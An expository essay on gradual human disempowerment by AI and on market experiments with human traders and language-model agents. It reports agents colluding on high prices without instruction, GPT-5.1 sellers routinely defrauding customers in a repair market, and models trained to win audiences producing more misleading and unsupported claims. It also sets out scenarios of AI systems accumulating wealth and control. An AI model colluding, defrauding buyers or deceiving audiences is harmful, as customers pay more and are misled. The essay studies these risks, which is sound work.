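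Owners wouldn't have to follow a fast-moving economy themselves, because AI systems could invest for them, as venture capitalists invest other people's money now. Competition wouldn't force them to give up their property either. An owner can let an AI system run her business without checking in, so that it moves as fast as any rival, and still own the profits. A similar objection to Critch's story of automated companies is that it doesn't explain how the shareholders lose out.

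The critique accepts that ownership would be narrow and that power would become highly concentrated among people. It disputes only the claim that everyone would lose power. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that AI which replaces labour reduces society's incentive to care about people and entrenches the already powerful. In the invented economy, 95 per cent of income no longer reaches people who used to live by working. They could pay for land and energy many times over if they owned an equal share of the machines, but if a few thousand families own them, everyone else depends on the tax.

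In reply to the critique, Kulveit argued that even people with savings would find it hard to keep their share of such a fast-changing economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Another defender observed that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. These points explain why many people would fall behind. They give less support to the claim that AI systems would end up with the wealth, since the entrepreneurs were people, and so are the investors who can buy shares in private companies.

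Kulveit and the critic also disagree about how safe property would be. Kulveit describes a property right as, in practice, often a row in a database run by a state or a company and backed by the state's force. The critic replied that property already depends completely on the state, and asked why that dependence would become more dangerous. The reason seems to be that people who lost their property could no longer fall back on work. A carpenter whose savings disappear can still earn a living, but someone who lives on dividends and loses them can't if nobody will pay for his labour.

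One proposal in the critique would give everyone a private income, making them less dependent on yearly decisions by the state. The government would give people money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. A later government could still take the investments away, but taking property from every voter is harder than failing to renew a benefit. The scheme would probably have to start before people lost the bargaining power they have because their labour is needed.

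The hardest part of the dispute concerns owners who keep their titles but no longer decide anything. Kulveit's example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its thirteenth-century predecessors collected money that the king could largely spend as he liked, whereas today's king has almost no say in what the agency does with the money it collects in his name. A commenter objected that the monarchs noticed they were losing this power. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what could happen to them. The history supports Kulveit's point that a title is worth little without the power to enforce it, but it is a poor model of gradual loss because much of the change came through war and the threat of war.

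A better example, also Kulveit's, is a philanthropist who sets up a foundation, hands it over to AI systems and tells them to advance science. They keep the foundation's intellectual property and reinvest everything it earns. If the founder changes his mind, he can't get the money back. The AI systems are doing what he asked, yet no living person receives the income or decides how to use it. Many endowments already carry out the wishes of dead donors, but they need human trustees and staff, and they spend much of their money on people. One AI-run foundation would be harmless, but a large number of them, all growing faster than the rest of the economy, could come to own most of it while still following their founders' instructions.

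Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects this arrangement to become normal because the best way to achieve any goal will be to give it to an AI system, along with resources, and stop interfering, and people who insist on staying in charge will lose to those who don't. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked when humans were ever in control. Cowen also pointed out that one person has almost no bargaining power against everyone else acting together, yet people rarely gang up this way. He doubted that AI systems in China and America would unite against humanity.

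Mowshowitz answers that the argument doesn't involve any such alliance. The butcher and the baker feed people without conspiring to, because customers can pay. Customers who had nothing to offer would go hungry without anybody wishing them harm. This answers Cowen's point about conspiracy, but it doesn't show that customers would have nothing to offer, which again depends on what they own. Mowshowitz's claim about autonomy is also stronger than competition requires. A fund manager may trade without consulting her clients and still owe them the profits. Autonomy would lead to lost property only if owners gave the property away, as the philanthropist did, or couldn't detect or prevent theft.

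### Whether anyone would raise the alarm

According to the critique, a few dozen people lead the countries and companies that matter most in AI. If AI systems reliably served them, these leaders could ask for an honest forecast and learn that they were about to lose power. They would have strong reasons to prevent it. AI might help them negotiate an agreement, and because they deal with each other repeatedly, each could punish the others for breaking it.

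Kulveit doubts that a few dozen people really control large institutions. The person nominally in charge of a state or corporation often serves it more than they control it. A government's AI systems would probably be loyal to the government as an institution, with officials approving what the systems propose. Making the systems loyal to the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist. The critic replied that officials could foresee this and change the systems' goals, or that a system loyal to the state might pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

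The critique also tries to build the best case for the other side, and its author found the result more convincing than expected. In this scenario, people prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths. An ideology that accepts machines taking over spreads because it makes people feel better about what they are doing anyway. Rival countries can't make a deal, because neither will let the other's AI systems inspect its own closely enough to verify that those systems will keep the deal. The author still thinks this scenario is unlikely, partly because companies' own employees would want truthful systems. He or she guesses that every human losing power, even though AI systems do what they should, is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

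Its author also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, because people will understand it better as it develops and will have stronger AI to help them. But Mowshowitz, writing about the original paper, warns that "gradual" might mean only a handful of years, and that the last chance to change course might come well before the worst harm. People could miss that chance in the invented economy, where their incomes rise eightfold while their share of income falls. Anyone who looked only at living standards would see no reason to act until the price of land caught up.

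It is easier to see how most people could lose their influence than how everyone could. That some people would keep theirs may be little comfort to someone with no capital, who can't afford the rent whether a machine or a billionaire owns the land, but it does affect which remedies are possible. Human owners have consciences and families and can fear a revolt, while an endowment that runs itself has no such motives to share its wealth and may be legally bound not to give anything away.

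### Models that take institutions for granted

In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit argues that most economic work on advanced AI assumes away these questions. A typical model assumes that the state enforces property rights, that people's preferences are fairly stable and that competitors are separate and countable. It treats labour as something people do and capital as something people own. AI systems might fit neither category, because they can learn and make decisions like workers but be reproduced like machines. If they own property and spend money on goals of their own, economists also have to decide whether to count that spending as consumption.

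Kulveit compares people dealing with AI systems to a five-year-old dealing with adults. Parents can change what a child wants, often just by explaining consequences or suggesting something new, and a child who traded with adults would be easy to cheat. The law therefore protects children from some kinds of influence. If AI systems understood people as well as parents understand a small child, adults might need similar protection, and economic models couldn't treat their preferences as given.

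He illustrates the problem with some arithmetic. Suppose a forecast depends on ten assumptions, any one of which could reverse its conclusion, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If the assumptions are independent, all ten hold with probability

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6 per cent. The calculation is a useful warning, but it applies to Kulveit's own argument as well. If each of the six claims in *Gradual Disempowerment* had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, all six would hold only about 26 per cent of the time. Neither calculation should be taken literally. Assumptions often stand or fall together, and Mowshowitz, for one, thinks the argument for disempowerment doesn't need all six claims.

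Kulveit doesn't object to simple models with a clearly stated scope. Restrepo's result about wages, for example, can be correct without settling who will own the computers or whether courts will protect the owners.

### What researchers expect

In one of the best-known surveys of researchers, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked a slightly different question. In 2021 they asked people working on AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely various scenarios were to be the cause. One scenario came from an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which society gets better at pursuing what it can measure and slowly loses the ability to pursue what it wants. The respondents disagreed widely, and no scenario stood out as the most likely.

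That scenario is close to gradual disempowerment, but it is more about poorly chosen targets than about people losing their economic usefulness. Respondents were asked to assume that a catastrophe had happened, so their answers don't give the overall probability of a slow one. The survey predates ChatGPT, so opinions may well have changed.

A much larger survey by AI Impacts in 2023 asked published AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, and 10 per cent when the question specified that people would be unable to control AI systems. The question covers disempowerment but combines it with extinction, and it doesn't separate slow failures from sudden ones. A researcher who expected people to become rich and powerless might reasonably have left that outcome out of their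 estimate.

Some individual estimates are far higher. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, well above the minimum he gave in 2021. Duvenaud gave a 70 to 80 per cent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. Neither figure comes from a model that others could check. Both men have written at length about this danger, so they are not a random sample of researchers.

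A survey that addressed the argument directly would ask how likely most people are to lose their influence even if AI systems obey their owners, and how likely the owners are to lose theirs.

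## Laboratory experiments with human traders and groups

Economists can test in a laboratory whether a market can find a good outcome that none of its traders knows, because they can decide in advance what every trader wants. They have run such experiments since the 1940s, mostly with students, though they cannot rerun a century of competition to check forecasts about it.

### Shouting prices in a classroom

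*An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) reported ten experiments, most of them with undergraduates. Smith gave each buyer a card showing the most she could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller a card showing the least he could accept. Traders saw only their own cards. A buyer's profit was the number on her card minus the price she paid, and a seller's was the price he received minus the number on his card.

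Anyone could raise a hand and call out an offer, and anyone on the other side could accept it. The deal was binding, and the two traders sat out the rest of the round. After five to ten minutes, when offers stopped leading to deals, Smith closed the market and opened a new round with the same cards. This is called a double auction because both buyers and sellers name prices. Most centralised financial markets use some version of it, according to *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026), which reran Smith's first experiment with AI agents.

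In that first experiment, the buyers' cards ran from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents, and the sellers had the same eleven numbers. At a price of $2.00, six buyers and six sellers would be willing to trade, so economic theory predicts six deals at about that price. If those twelve trade with one another, their profits add up to $7.50, the most the group can earn. But Smith pointed out that the rules also allowed each buyer to trade with the seller who held the same number. That would have produced eleven deals, the most possible, and no profit for anyone.

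Allocative efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that a market realises, so it would be 100 per cent in the first case and zero in the second. Smith mainly tracked prices, using the measure

$$\alpha = 100\,\frac{\sigma_0}{P_0}$$

Here $P_0$ is the predicted price and $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation of actual prices around it, roughly their typical distance from the prediction. If everyone had traded at $2.50, $\alpha$ would have been 25 even though prices wouldn't have varied.

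| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion $\alpha$ | 11.8 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Average price | $1.80 | $1.86 | $2.02 | $2.03 | $2.03 |
| Deals | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The typical distance of trade prices from $2.00 fell from about 24 cents to 7 cents over five rounds, although none of the traders knew that $2.00 was the predicted price. The group came close to a price that no member could have worked out from one card, which is a small demonstration of Hayek's claim that prices combine information spread among many people.

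The results depended heavily on how people traded. Edward Chamberlin had earlier let students walk around and haggle in pairs. Gjerstad and Shachat recount in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that prices were volatile and the students realised only part of the possible gains. Smith made every offer public and repeated the rounds, so people could learn from one another's deals.

In one experiment he let only sellers name prices, as in most shops. The predicted price was $2.25, but five eager buyers accepted offers between $2.69 and $2.80 in the first round, then saw others pay as little as $2.00. They refused high offers after that, and prices stayed below the prediction. The rule had seemed to favour sellers but helped buyers instead, and this market showed the clearest failure to settle.

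Prices also stayed above the predicted $3.10 when every seller's cost was $3.10. Sellers would have earned nothing at that price, and they held out for about 20 cents more. In a later run, Smith paid participants their profits in real money, plus five cents per deal, and by the third round every deal was at $3.10.

Smith concluded that even a small market tends strongly toward the predicted price as long as all offers and deals are public and traders don't collude. This is good evidence about efficiency but weaker evidence about human welfare, because the experimenter set each buyer's maximum price by writing it on a card, whereas the most a real buyer will pay depends partly on how rich she is.

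### Traders who choose prices at random

Smith's students were trying to make a profit, but Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder discovered, partly by accident, that such effort may matter little. In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) recalls that after the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on computer trading, he taught a course in which students wrote trading programs. The students wanted to compete against their teacher's program, so he and Gode wrote one.

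Gode and Sunder tested a trading program that was a single line of code. As a seller, it asked for a random price between its cost and $200. As a buyer, it offered a random price between zero and the most the good was worth to it. The program had no memory, didn't learn and didn't try to maximise profit. Yet when twelve copies traded with one another, prices ended up close to the predicted range of $82 to $86, and the market realised about 99 per cent of the possible gains, virtually the same as a market of students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this, and found many, but none that changed the result.

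*An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) describes experiments published in 1993 that used five different sets of costs and values. The researchers ran each set with people, with random programs that could not make a loss, and with random programs that could offer any price, even at a loss. The programs that could make losses traded at wildly varying prices and wasted much of the possible gain.

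Random offers can work because the limit on losses makes them informative. Suppose a seller in Smith's first market is asking $2.00. A buyer who bids at random will offer $2.00 or more 38 per cent of the time if their card shows $3.25, 11 per cent of the time if it shows $2.25, and never if it shows $1.75. The buyers who value the good most therefore tend to buy first.

The rule that the highest offer wins does the rest. Suppose a seller has one item that cost nothing to make. One buyer values it at $1, and a huge crowd of others value it at some smaller amount, $\beta$ dollars. If the seller picks a buyer blindly, someone from the crowd will almost certainly get the item, and the gain is only $\beta$, which could be close to nothing. Now let every buyer make a random offer up to their own value, and sell to the highest. In such a large crowd somebody will offer almost exactly $\beta$, and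 the buyer who values the item at $1 will beat that with probability $1-\beta$. The expected gain, as a share of what is possible, is

$$E = (1-\beta)\times 1 + \beta\times\beta = 1-\beta+\beta^2$$

If the crowd values the item at 10 cents, it rarely wins the item, and $E$ is 91 per cent. At 90 cents, the crowd usually wins, but each mistake wastes only 10 cents, so $E$ is again 91 per cent. $E$ is lowest, at 75 per cent, when the crowd values the item at 50 cents. Sunder gives the same lower limit and reports that it rises to 81 per cent when sellers name prices as well. These results don't require any buyer to weigh the chance of winning against the profit. Sunder concludes that a certain kind of intelligence, the ability to extract the gains from trade, seems to be "embedded in the rules and structure" of markets.

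The result is weaker for prices than for efficiency. Gjerstad and Shachat compared the spread of prices within a round and found a typical standard deviation of 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. They point out that nobody on a real grain exchange would say the price of wheat had settled if it jumped by hundreds of dollars per contract all day and did the same the next day. A simple program that learned which offers others were likely to accept did about as well as people, with a standard deviation of 1.74.

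Even the average price among random traders does not always match the predicted price. According to *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019), the researcher Dave Cliff showed that Gode and Sunder had chosen costs and values for which the two happen to be equal. In other markets, such as those where every seller has the same cost, they can be far apart. A market can also realise nearly all the gains from trade but distribute them haphazardly. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) notes that Gode and Sunder themselves reported that random traders did worse than people on "profit dispersion", which measures how far each trader's profit is from what it would be if everyone traded at the predicted price.

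Critics also dispute whether the bar on losses is a market rule. Gode and Sunder treated it as a budget limit that the market enforces. But an exchange can check only that a buyer has the money. If she has $100 and offers $50 for a lunch that is worth $5 to her, no market rule stops her. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that refusing bad deals is a form of rationality on the traders' part. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, agrees that the programs have more than zero intelligence, and notes that in the 1840s the French engineer Jules Dupuit was already analysing people who avoid losses without seeking the greatest gain. In his later account, Sunder also assumes that traders have the judgement to avoid losses.

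The critics seem right, so the experiment implies that a market can work without clever traders but needs traders who know what a thing is worth to them. If a salesman misleads a buyer about a used car, the buyer is in the same position as the programs that could make losses, and good auction rules won't protect him.

Accelerationists can fairly cite the random traders as evidence that a market needs no central direction to be efficient. But somebody had to write the rules that made offers binding and put the highest bid first. Without those rules, the same traders would have missed most of the gains from trade in some markets. The finding is therefore better evidence for designing markets well than for governments leaving them alone.

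### Whether some groups are smarter in general

Members of a committee, unlike traders in an auction, have to discuss things, and they can hinder each other. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues asked whether some small groups are better than others at a wide range of tasks. They gave groups tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over scarce resources. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities that could account for many related scores. Psychologists use the same method to infer a general intelligence in individuals, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

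Groups that did well on one task also tended to do well on the rest, and a single factor accounted for more of the variation than any other. Woolley and colleagues called this factor collective intelligence. It was only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence among members, and more closely related to how well they could read other people's emotions and how evenly they took turns speaking.

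This factor measures how well a group performs compared with other groups, not with its own best member. A group could beat every other group on every task and still do worse than its cleverest member would have done alone. Woolley's experiment is therefore evidence about what makes some groups better than others, but it does not show whether forming a group is worthwhile.

Critics, including Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson, doubted that the scores showed a general ability. The scores might instead reflect differences in effort. Suppose one group in ten hardly tries and scores three standard deviations lower on every task, but scores on different tasks are otherwise unrelated. Scores on any two tasks would still correlate at about 0.45, because the same groups would do badly on both. Factor analysis would then produce a general factor that measured only effort.

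In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and again found a general factor. The way a group worked together predicted its performance better than its members' individual skill did. Pooling makes a fluke less likely, but the team included the original author, so the meta-analysis isn't an independent check. The correlations also don't show that teaching people to take turns would make a group more capable, since capable groups may find it easier to share a conversation.

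### Money for the life of a mouse

Trading in Smith's auctions harmed nobody outside the room. In 2013, Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment in which participants could take money, in which case a mouse would die, or refuse it and let the mouse live. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed, so the experiment saved some of them. Some participants decided alone. Others bargained in a market, where the seller was responsible for a mouse and the buyer had the money. If they agreed on a price, they divided the money and the mouse died.

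Falk and Szech found that people were more willing to accept a mouse's death for a given sum of money in a market than when they decided alone. They concluded that markets erode moral values.

One person's choice is hard to compare with a deal that takes two. Suppose half of all people would take money to let a mouse die, and nobody's values change. If people are paired at random, only a quarter of the mice die, because both people must be willing. If many buyers and sellers can search for willing partners, up to half of the mice die. A fair comparison therefore has to look at what each person would accept, not at how many deals take place.

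Traders also faced the choice repeatedly, while people who decided alone faced it once. Someone who gives in to temptation one time in ten has about a 65 per cent chance of giving in at least once over ten rounds. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later repeated the experiment with an added condition and concluded that repetition, not trading, explained the decline.

In a market with many traders, a person may also care about the mouse as much as before but think that refusing won't help, because somebody else will make the deal. This affects which remedy makes sense. If markets change people's values, a society might want to keep some things out of them, but if people only feel powerless, a rule that binds everyone could be enough, much like the agreements that can end a multipolar trap.

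Because so much depends on the design, Christoph Huber and colleagues invited research teams to design their own experiments on whether competition erodes moral behaviour, and ran 45 of the designs in a 2023 study. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, but the results varied considerably between designs. A researcher who had run only one of them could have reached a much stronger conclusion, or the opposite one.

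A small average effect is weak support for the claim that competition corrupts people. It matters less to the argument that competition selects against what people value, because these experiments compare behaviour with and without competition but don't let less scrupulous participants take over the others' businesses. Even if competition changed nobody's behaviour, dishonest people could come to run most firms if dishonesty were profitable.

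### From one market to an economy

Laboratory experiments are unusually good for identifying causes. Smith could change who was allowed to name prices while keeping the same cards, which no historian can do with a real economy. But he also kept the cards the same from round to round so that prices had time to settle, and he acknowledged that conditions in real markets may never stay the same long enough for this to happen.

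In an experiment with graduate students, he raised demand after prices had settled to within 1 per cent of the prediction, and prices overshot. The new predicted price was $3.45, but the average in the next round was $3.68, and two sellers whose costs were too high to sell profitably at the predicted price made sales. Prices moved back toward the prediction one round later. In a pilot experiment where sellers had to decide in advance whether to produce, and lost their costs if they couldn't sell, prices approached the prediction more slowly than before.

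Smith's buyers also couldn't resell what they bought. Laboratory markets for assets that people can hold and trade again have been much less reliable, because traders start to bet on one another's behaviour. Economies contain many such assets, and their markets depend on one another. Sunder reports that random traders can also perform well across several linked markets, but that efficiency falls when goods can pile up in inventories between the markets.

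The longest-running arguments about markets concern things these experiments hold fixed. Every trader in Smith's classroom started fresh each round. A buyer couldn't lose her home after a bad round or be replaced by a machine, and a seller couldn't use his profits to buy out his rivals or persuade Smith to let only sellers name prices.

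## Experiments with AI agents in competitive markets

Researchers can now run market experiments with AI agents instead of students to test whether rules that work well for people also work for software. Struski and colleagues used the same values and costs as Smith's first experiment, so theory again predicted six deals per round at about $2.00. Each market had eleven buyers and eleven sellers, all running on the same language model and instructed to maximise profit. They ran ten separate markets of five rounds with each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

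| | Deals per round | Efficiency, lowest and highest round | Price dispersion in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3 to 5.4 | 58% to 83% | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2 to 3.8 | 36% to 67% | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 to 6.2 | 79% to 91% | 11.7 |
| Smith's students | 5 to 7 | not reported | 3.5 |

None of the models matched the students. GPT-5.4 mini came closest. Its markets realised 91 per cent of the possible gains in the last round, but its prices still varied about three times as much as the students'. With Gemini, prices were slightly more scattered at the end than at the start.

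### Haggling by the cent

The larger GPT model, GPT-5.4, did badly mainly because its agents often failed to close deals. A computer picked one trader at a time at random, up to 300 times a round. That trader could accept the best offer from the other side or improve on the best offer from its own side, and most improvements were one cent. Gemini's agents accepted offers when the gap between the best bid and the best asking price was about 50 cents on average. GPT-5.4's agents mostly waited until the gap was almost zero, and the round often ended first.

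Suppose every deal starts from a gap of $1 and each turn narrows it by a cent. Traders who wait for the gap to close need 100 turns per deal, so they complete three deals in 300 turns. Traders who accept when the gap is 50 cents need 50 turns per deal and complete all six.

Holding out can make sense for one trader and still be bad for the group. Suppose a buyer and a seller could split a gain of $1 equally. If the buyer demands 60 cents instead and has an 85 per cent chance of getting it, her expected profit rises from 50 cents to 51. The seller's falls to 34 cents, so together they lose 15 cents on average. The buyer's extra 10 cents comes from the seller, but a missed deal destroys the whole gain. If every trader holds out in half of their negotiations and faces a trader who holds out in the other half, the average profit falls to 42.5 cents.

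However, GPT-5.4's agents bargained stubbornly rather than skillfully. When the other side made the opening offer, their first offer in reply was almost always at their own limit, giving up all their possible profit before any bargaining. Gode and Sunder's random traders did far better in a somewhat different market, probably because random offers often jump far enough to close a deal.

Longer rounds might have produced more deals, though Struski and colleagues point out that a slow market wastes gains in the meantime. They also warn that they didn't design the experiment to test the effect of model size. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) found that the larger model did better in a double auction where each trader acted only once a round and so couldn't haggle by the cent. GPT-5 realised 89 per cent of the possible gains, and GPT-5 mini realised 80 per cent.

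Chupilkin mainly studied the trading rules. He tested four models, giving four buyers and four sellers the same values and costs under five sets of rules. In a call market, where everybody submits a sealed offer and a computer matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, the agents realised on average 89 per cent of the possible gains from trade. They realised 72 per cent in the double auction, about 66 per cent when only one side named prices, and 56 per cent when they bargained in random pairs. Chamberlin's students also did poorly when they haggled in pairs. When only sellers named prices, buyers took 84 per cent of the gains; the same rule also helped buyers in Smith's experiment.

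Different models did best under different auction rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash realised all the gains from trade in the call market but only 35 per cent in the double auction. If agents trade too little, changing the auction may be an easier fix than using a better model, but somebody has to notice the problem and make the change.

### Prices that stay high

Sellers have little room to keep prices up in auctions with many traders, but when there are only a few sellers, each can learn that undercutting the others raises its profits only briefly. Economists began to discuss such "algorithmic collusion" around 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), and a 2020 experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues made it a prominent issue. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation and gradually favours those with high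 scores. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other did the same for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a simple model to explain when this works. Let $\pi^c$ be a seller's profit per week while both keep prices high, $\pi^d$ its profit in a week when it undercuts the other, and $\pi^*$ its profit once both compete. Let $\delta$ be the weight the seller gives to next week's profit relative to this week's. If undercutting ends the high prices for good, it doesn't pay as long as

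$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi^d - \pi^c}{\pi^d - \pi^*}$$

For example, if the three profits are 10, 15 and 6, a seller keeps its price high when it values profit next week at more than five-ninths of the same profit this week. An impatient seller undercuts, and a patient rival who expects this has no reason to keep its own price high.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts how Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer extended the question to language models, testing whether such agents would reach high prices even if nobody instructed or intended them to. The agents did so under various wordings of their instructions, though the wording affected how high prices went. Keppo and colleagues then tested whether the result holds when the sellers differ. Their agents, which ran on the model DeepSeek-R1, had data on their own past prices, sales and profits but no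 information about how demand worked.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
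| Five patient agents | 3% |

High prices don't always prove collusion. Struski and colleagues note that their agents often failed to reach the competitive price even in an auction with 22 traders, so high prices may only show that the agents trade badly. Keppo and colleagues' short-sighted agents help answer this objection, because the same model priced competitively when its instructions gave it no reason to think about the future. Buyers overpay in either case, but breaking up a cartel won't lower prices that result from the sellers' incompetence.

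The results give some support to the e/acc argument for variety, since differences in patience, information and software mostly brought prices down. A difference in model size did not have this effect when Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one. The smaller model followed the larger one's lead, and prices stayed 21 per cent above the competitive level. Variety may also be hard to maintain if most firms rent their agents from the same few developers.

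Most experiments on this subject have only two sellers, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes. This makes collusion easier than in many real markets. Prices may also end up competitive if a program learns by working out what it would have earned at other prices, because it can then discover that undercutting rivals is profitable. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models chose how much of several products to sell. Given a memory of past rounds, the firms limited competition by dividing the products among themselves, without exchanging any messages.

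### Prices that fall below cost

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) found the opposite failure in *Agent Bazaar*. Five firms, all run by the same model, sold an identical product for a simulated year. Each unit cost them 1. Each day, about 30 customers each compared three firms and bought from the cheapest of them. Every firm started with 500 in cash and paid 2 in overheads and 5 per cent of its cash in tax each day, so a firm that sold nothing would go bankrupt in under two months.

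In many of the markets, firms undercut one another until they were selling at a loss. Over three runs, 13 of the 15 firms went bankrupt with Gemini 3 Flash and 10 of the 15 with GPT-5.4. The survivors then charged more than three times cost, so the low prices lasted only until the competitors failed. No firm failed with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the market's rules didn't make collapse inevitable.

Karten and colleagues told some firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their rivals did. This helped when customers compared few firms. But when customers could compare all five, more than 65 per cent of firms failed with every model, even if all five had this instruction. Selling below cost is therefore probably not the only cause of the bankruptcies. If every customer sees every price, a firm that charges slightly more than the others sells almost nothing, and overheads and tax use up its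 cash. Real customers often stay with a familiar shop or don't notice small price differences, so the simulation may exaggerate how quickly firms fail.

It is also unclear which prices count as healthy. A firm with a fifth of the customers sells about six units a day, so it can cover its overheads, before tax, at a price of about 1.33, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's firms charged about 1.94. Karten and colleagues count this as a success because the firms survived, but a competition authority might ask why none of them undercut the others.

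Karten and colleagues also trained a model to keep the market stable. With the trained agents present, 68 per cent of their untrained competitors survived, compared with none before the training. This suggests that developers can train an agent to account for the whole market, at least against opponents that don't change. They haven't tested the trained model against rivals that keep adapting to it.

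### Sellers who know more than buyers

Customers often can't tell whether they needed an expensive repair. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested GPT-5.1 in such a market, with four sellers competing for four customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the sellers knew which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and cured only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and cured both. A cure was worth 10 to the customer, and she got 1.6 if she stayed out of the market.

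A purely selfish seller gives every customer the cheap treatment but charges for the expensive one. The customer then has a 50 per cent chance of a cure, worth 5 on average, so she should refuse to pay more than 3.4. In theory, competition should bring the price down to 3. Sellers run by GPT-5.1 planned this fraud when they had no instruction to care about customers, but with no stated goal they asked for about 8 on average. Customers stayed away and the market collapsed. When the rules required sellers to cure everyone they treated, all the customers took part.

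When the same agents met for 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices until most customers joined, but kept cheating. Sellers with no stated goal gave the cheap treatment for 99.8 per cent of big problems, compared with 73 per cent for human sellers in a 2011 experiment with nearly the same design. When customers could recognise individual sellers, the rate fell only to 87 per cent for the agents, compared with 64 per cent for people. The customers seem to have judged sellers by price alone, without working out what each seller had an incentive to do.

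Erlei and Meub also compare efficiency, and here the agents' markets did better than people's in some conditions and worse in others. Without a way to check which treatment they got or to recognise sellers, the figures are 47 per cent for agents and 13 per cent for people. When customers could check the treatment, the figures are 9 and 34 per cent. These numbers seem less reliable than the fraud rates. If sellers never cure a big problem and half the customers have one, each treatment creates an average gain of 3, compared with 6 under honest treatment and 1.6 if the customer stays out. Expected efficiency is then at most

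$$\frac{3 - 1.6}{6 - 1.6} \approx 32\%$$

The agents could reach 47 per cent only because the customers who traded had small problems more often than intended. This may also explain some of the differences between conditions.

Instructions greatly affected the sellers' honesty. When Erlei and Meub told the sellers to care only about fairness, or only about the total gain, the cheap treatment for big problems became rare, at 13 per cent or less in every condition of the repeated game. The same model can therefore cheat customers habitually or advise them mostly honestly, depending on an instruction they never see.

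In another part of *Agent Bazaar*, twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers, but one fraudster controlled up to nine of the sellers. It described poor cars as good ones and replaced any identity whose reputation fell too low. Karten and colleagues built the fraudster into the simulation, so the experiment tests how well buyers defend themselves but does not test whether agents would invent the scheme. The buyers did fairly well. Even when nine of the twelve sellers were fake, the fraudster took only 10 to 17 per cent of the revenue. But buyers also became more cautious and made about 40 per cent fewer bids than when three sellers were fake, so fraud can harm honest sellers even when it rarely succeeds.

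### Training models to win

Agents may also become less honest when developers train them to compete. In *Moloch's Bargain*, named after the figure Alexander used for multipolar traps, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to these sources.

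GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou trained each model in two ways, one using only the winning texts and the other adding the audience's comments. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the texts for problems. The table gives the share of texts with each problem. A range means that the two training methods led to different results.

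| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% to 1.43% | 2.28% | 2.41% to 2.60% |
| Populist campaign language | 26.7% | 29.9% to 30.0% | 23.0% | 24.5% to 25.0% |
| Unsupported numbers in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.0% to 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Unsupported numbers in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.0% to 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% to 6.6% |
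| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.7% to 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% to 1.4% |

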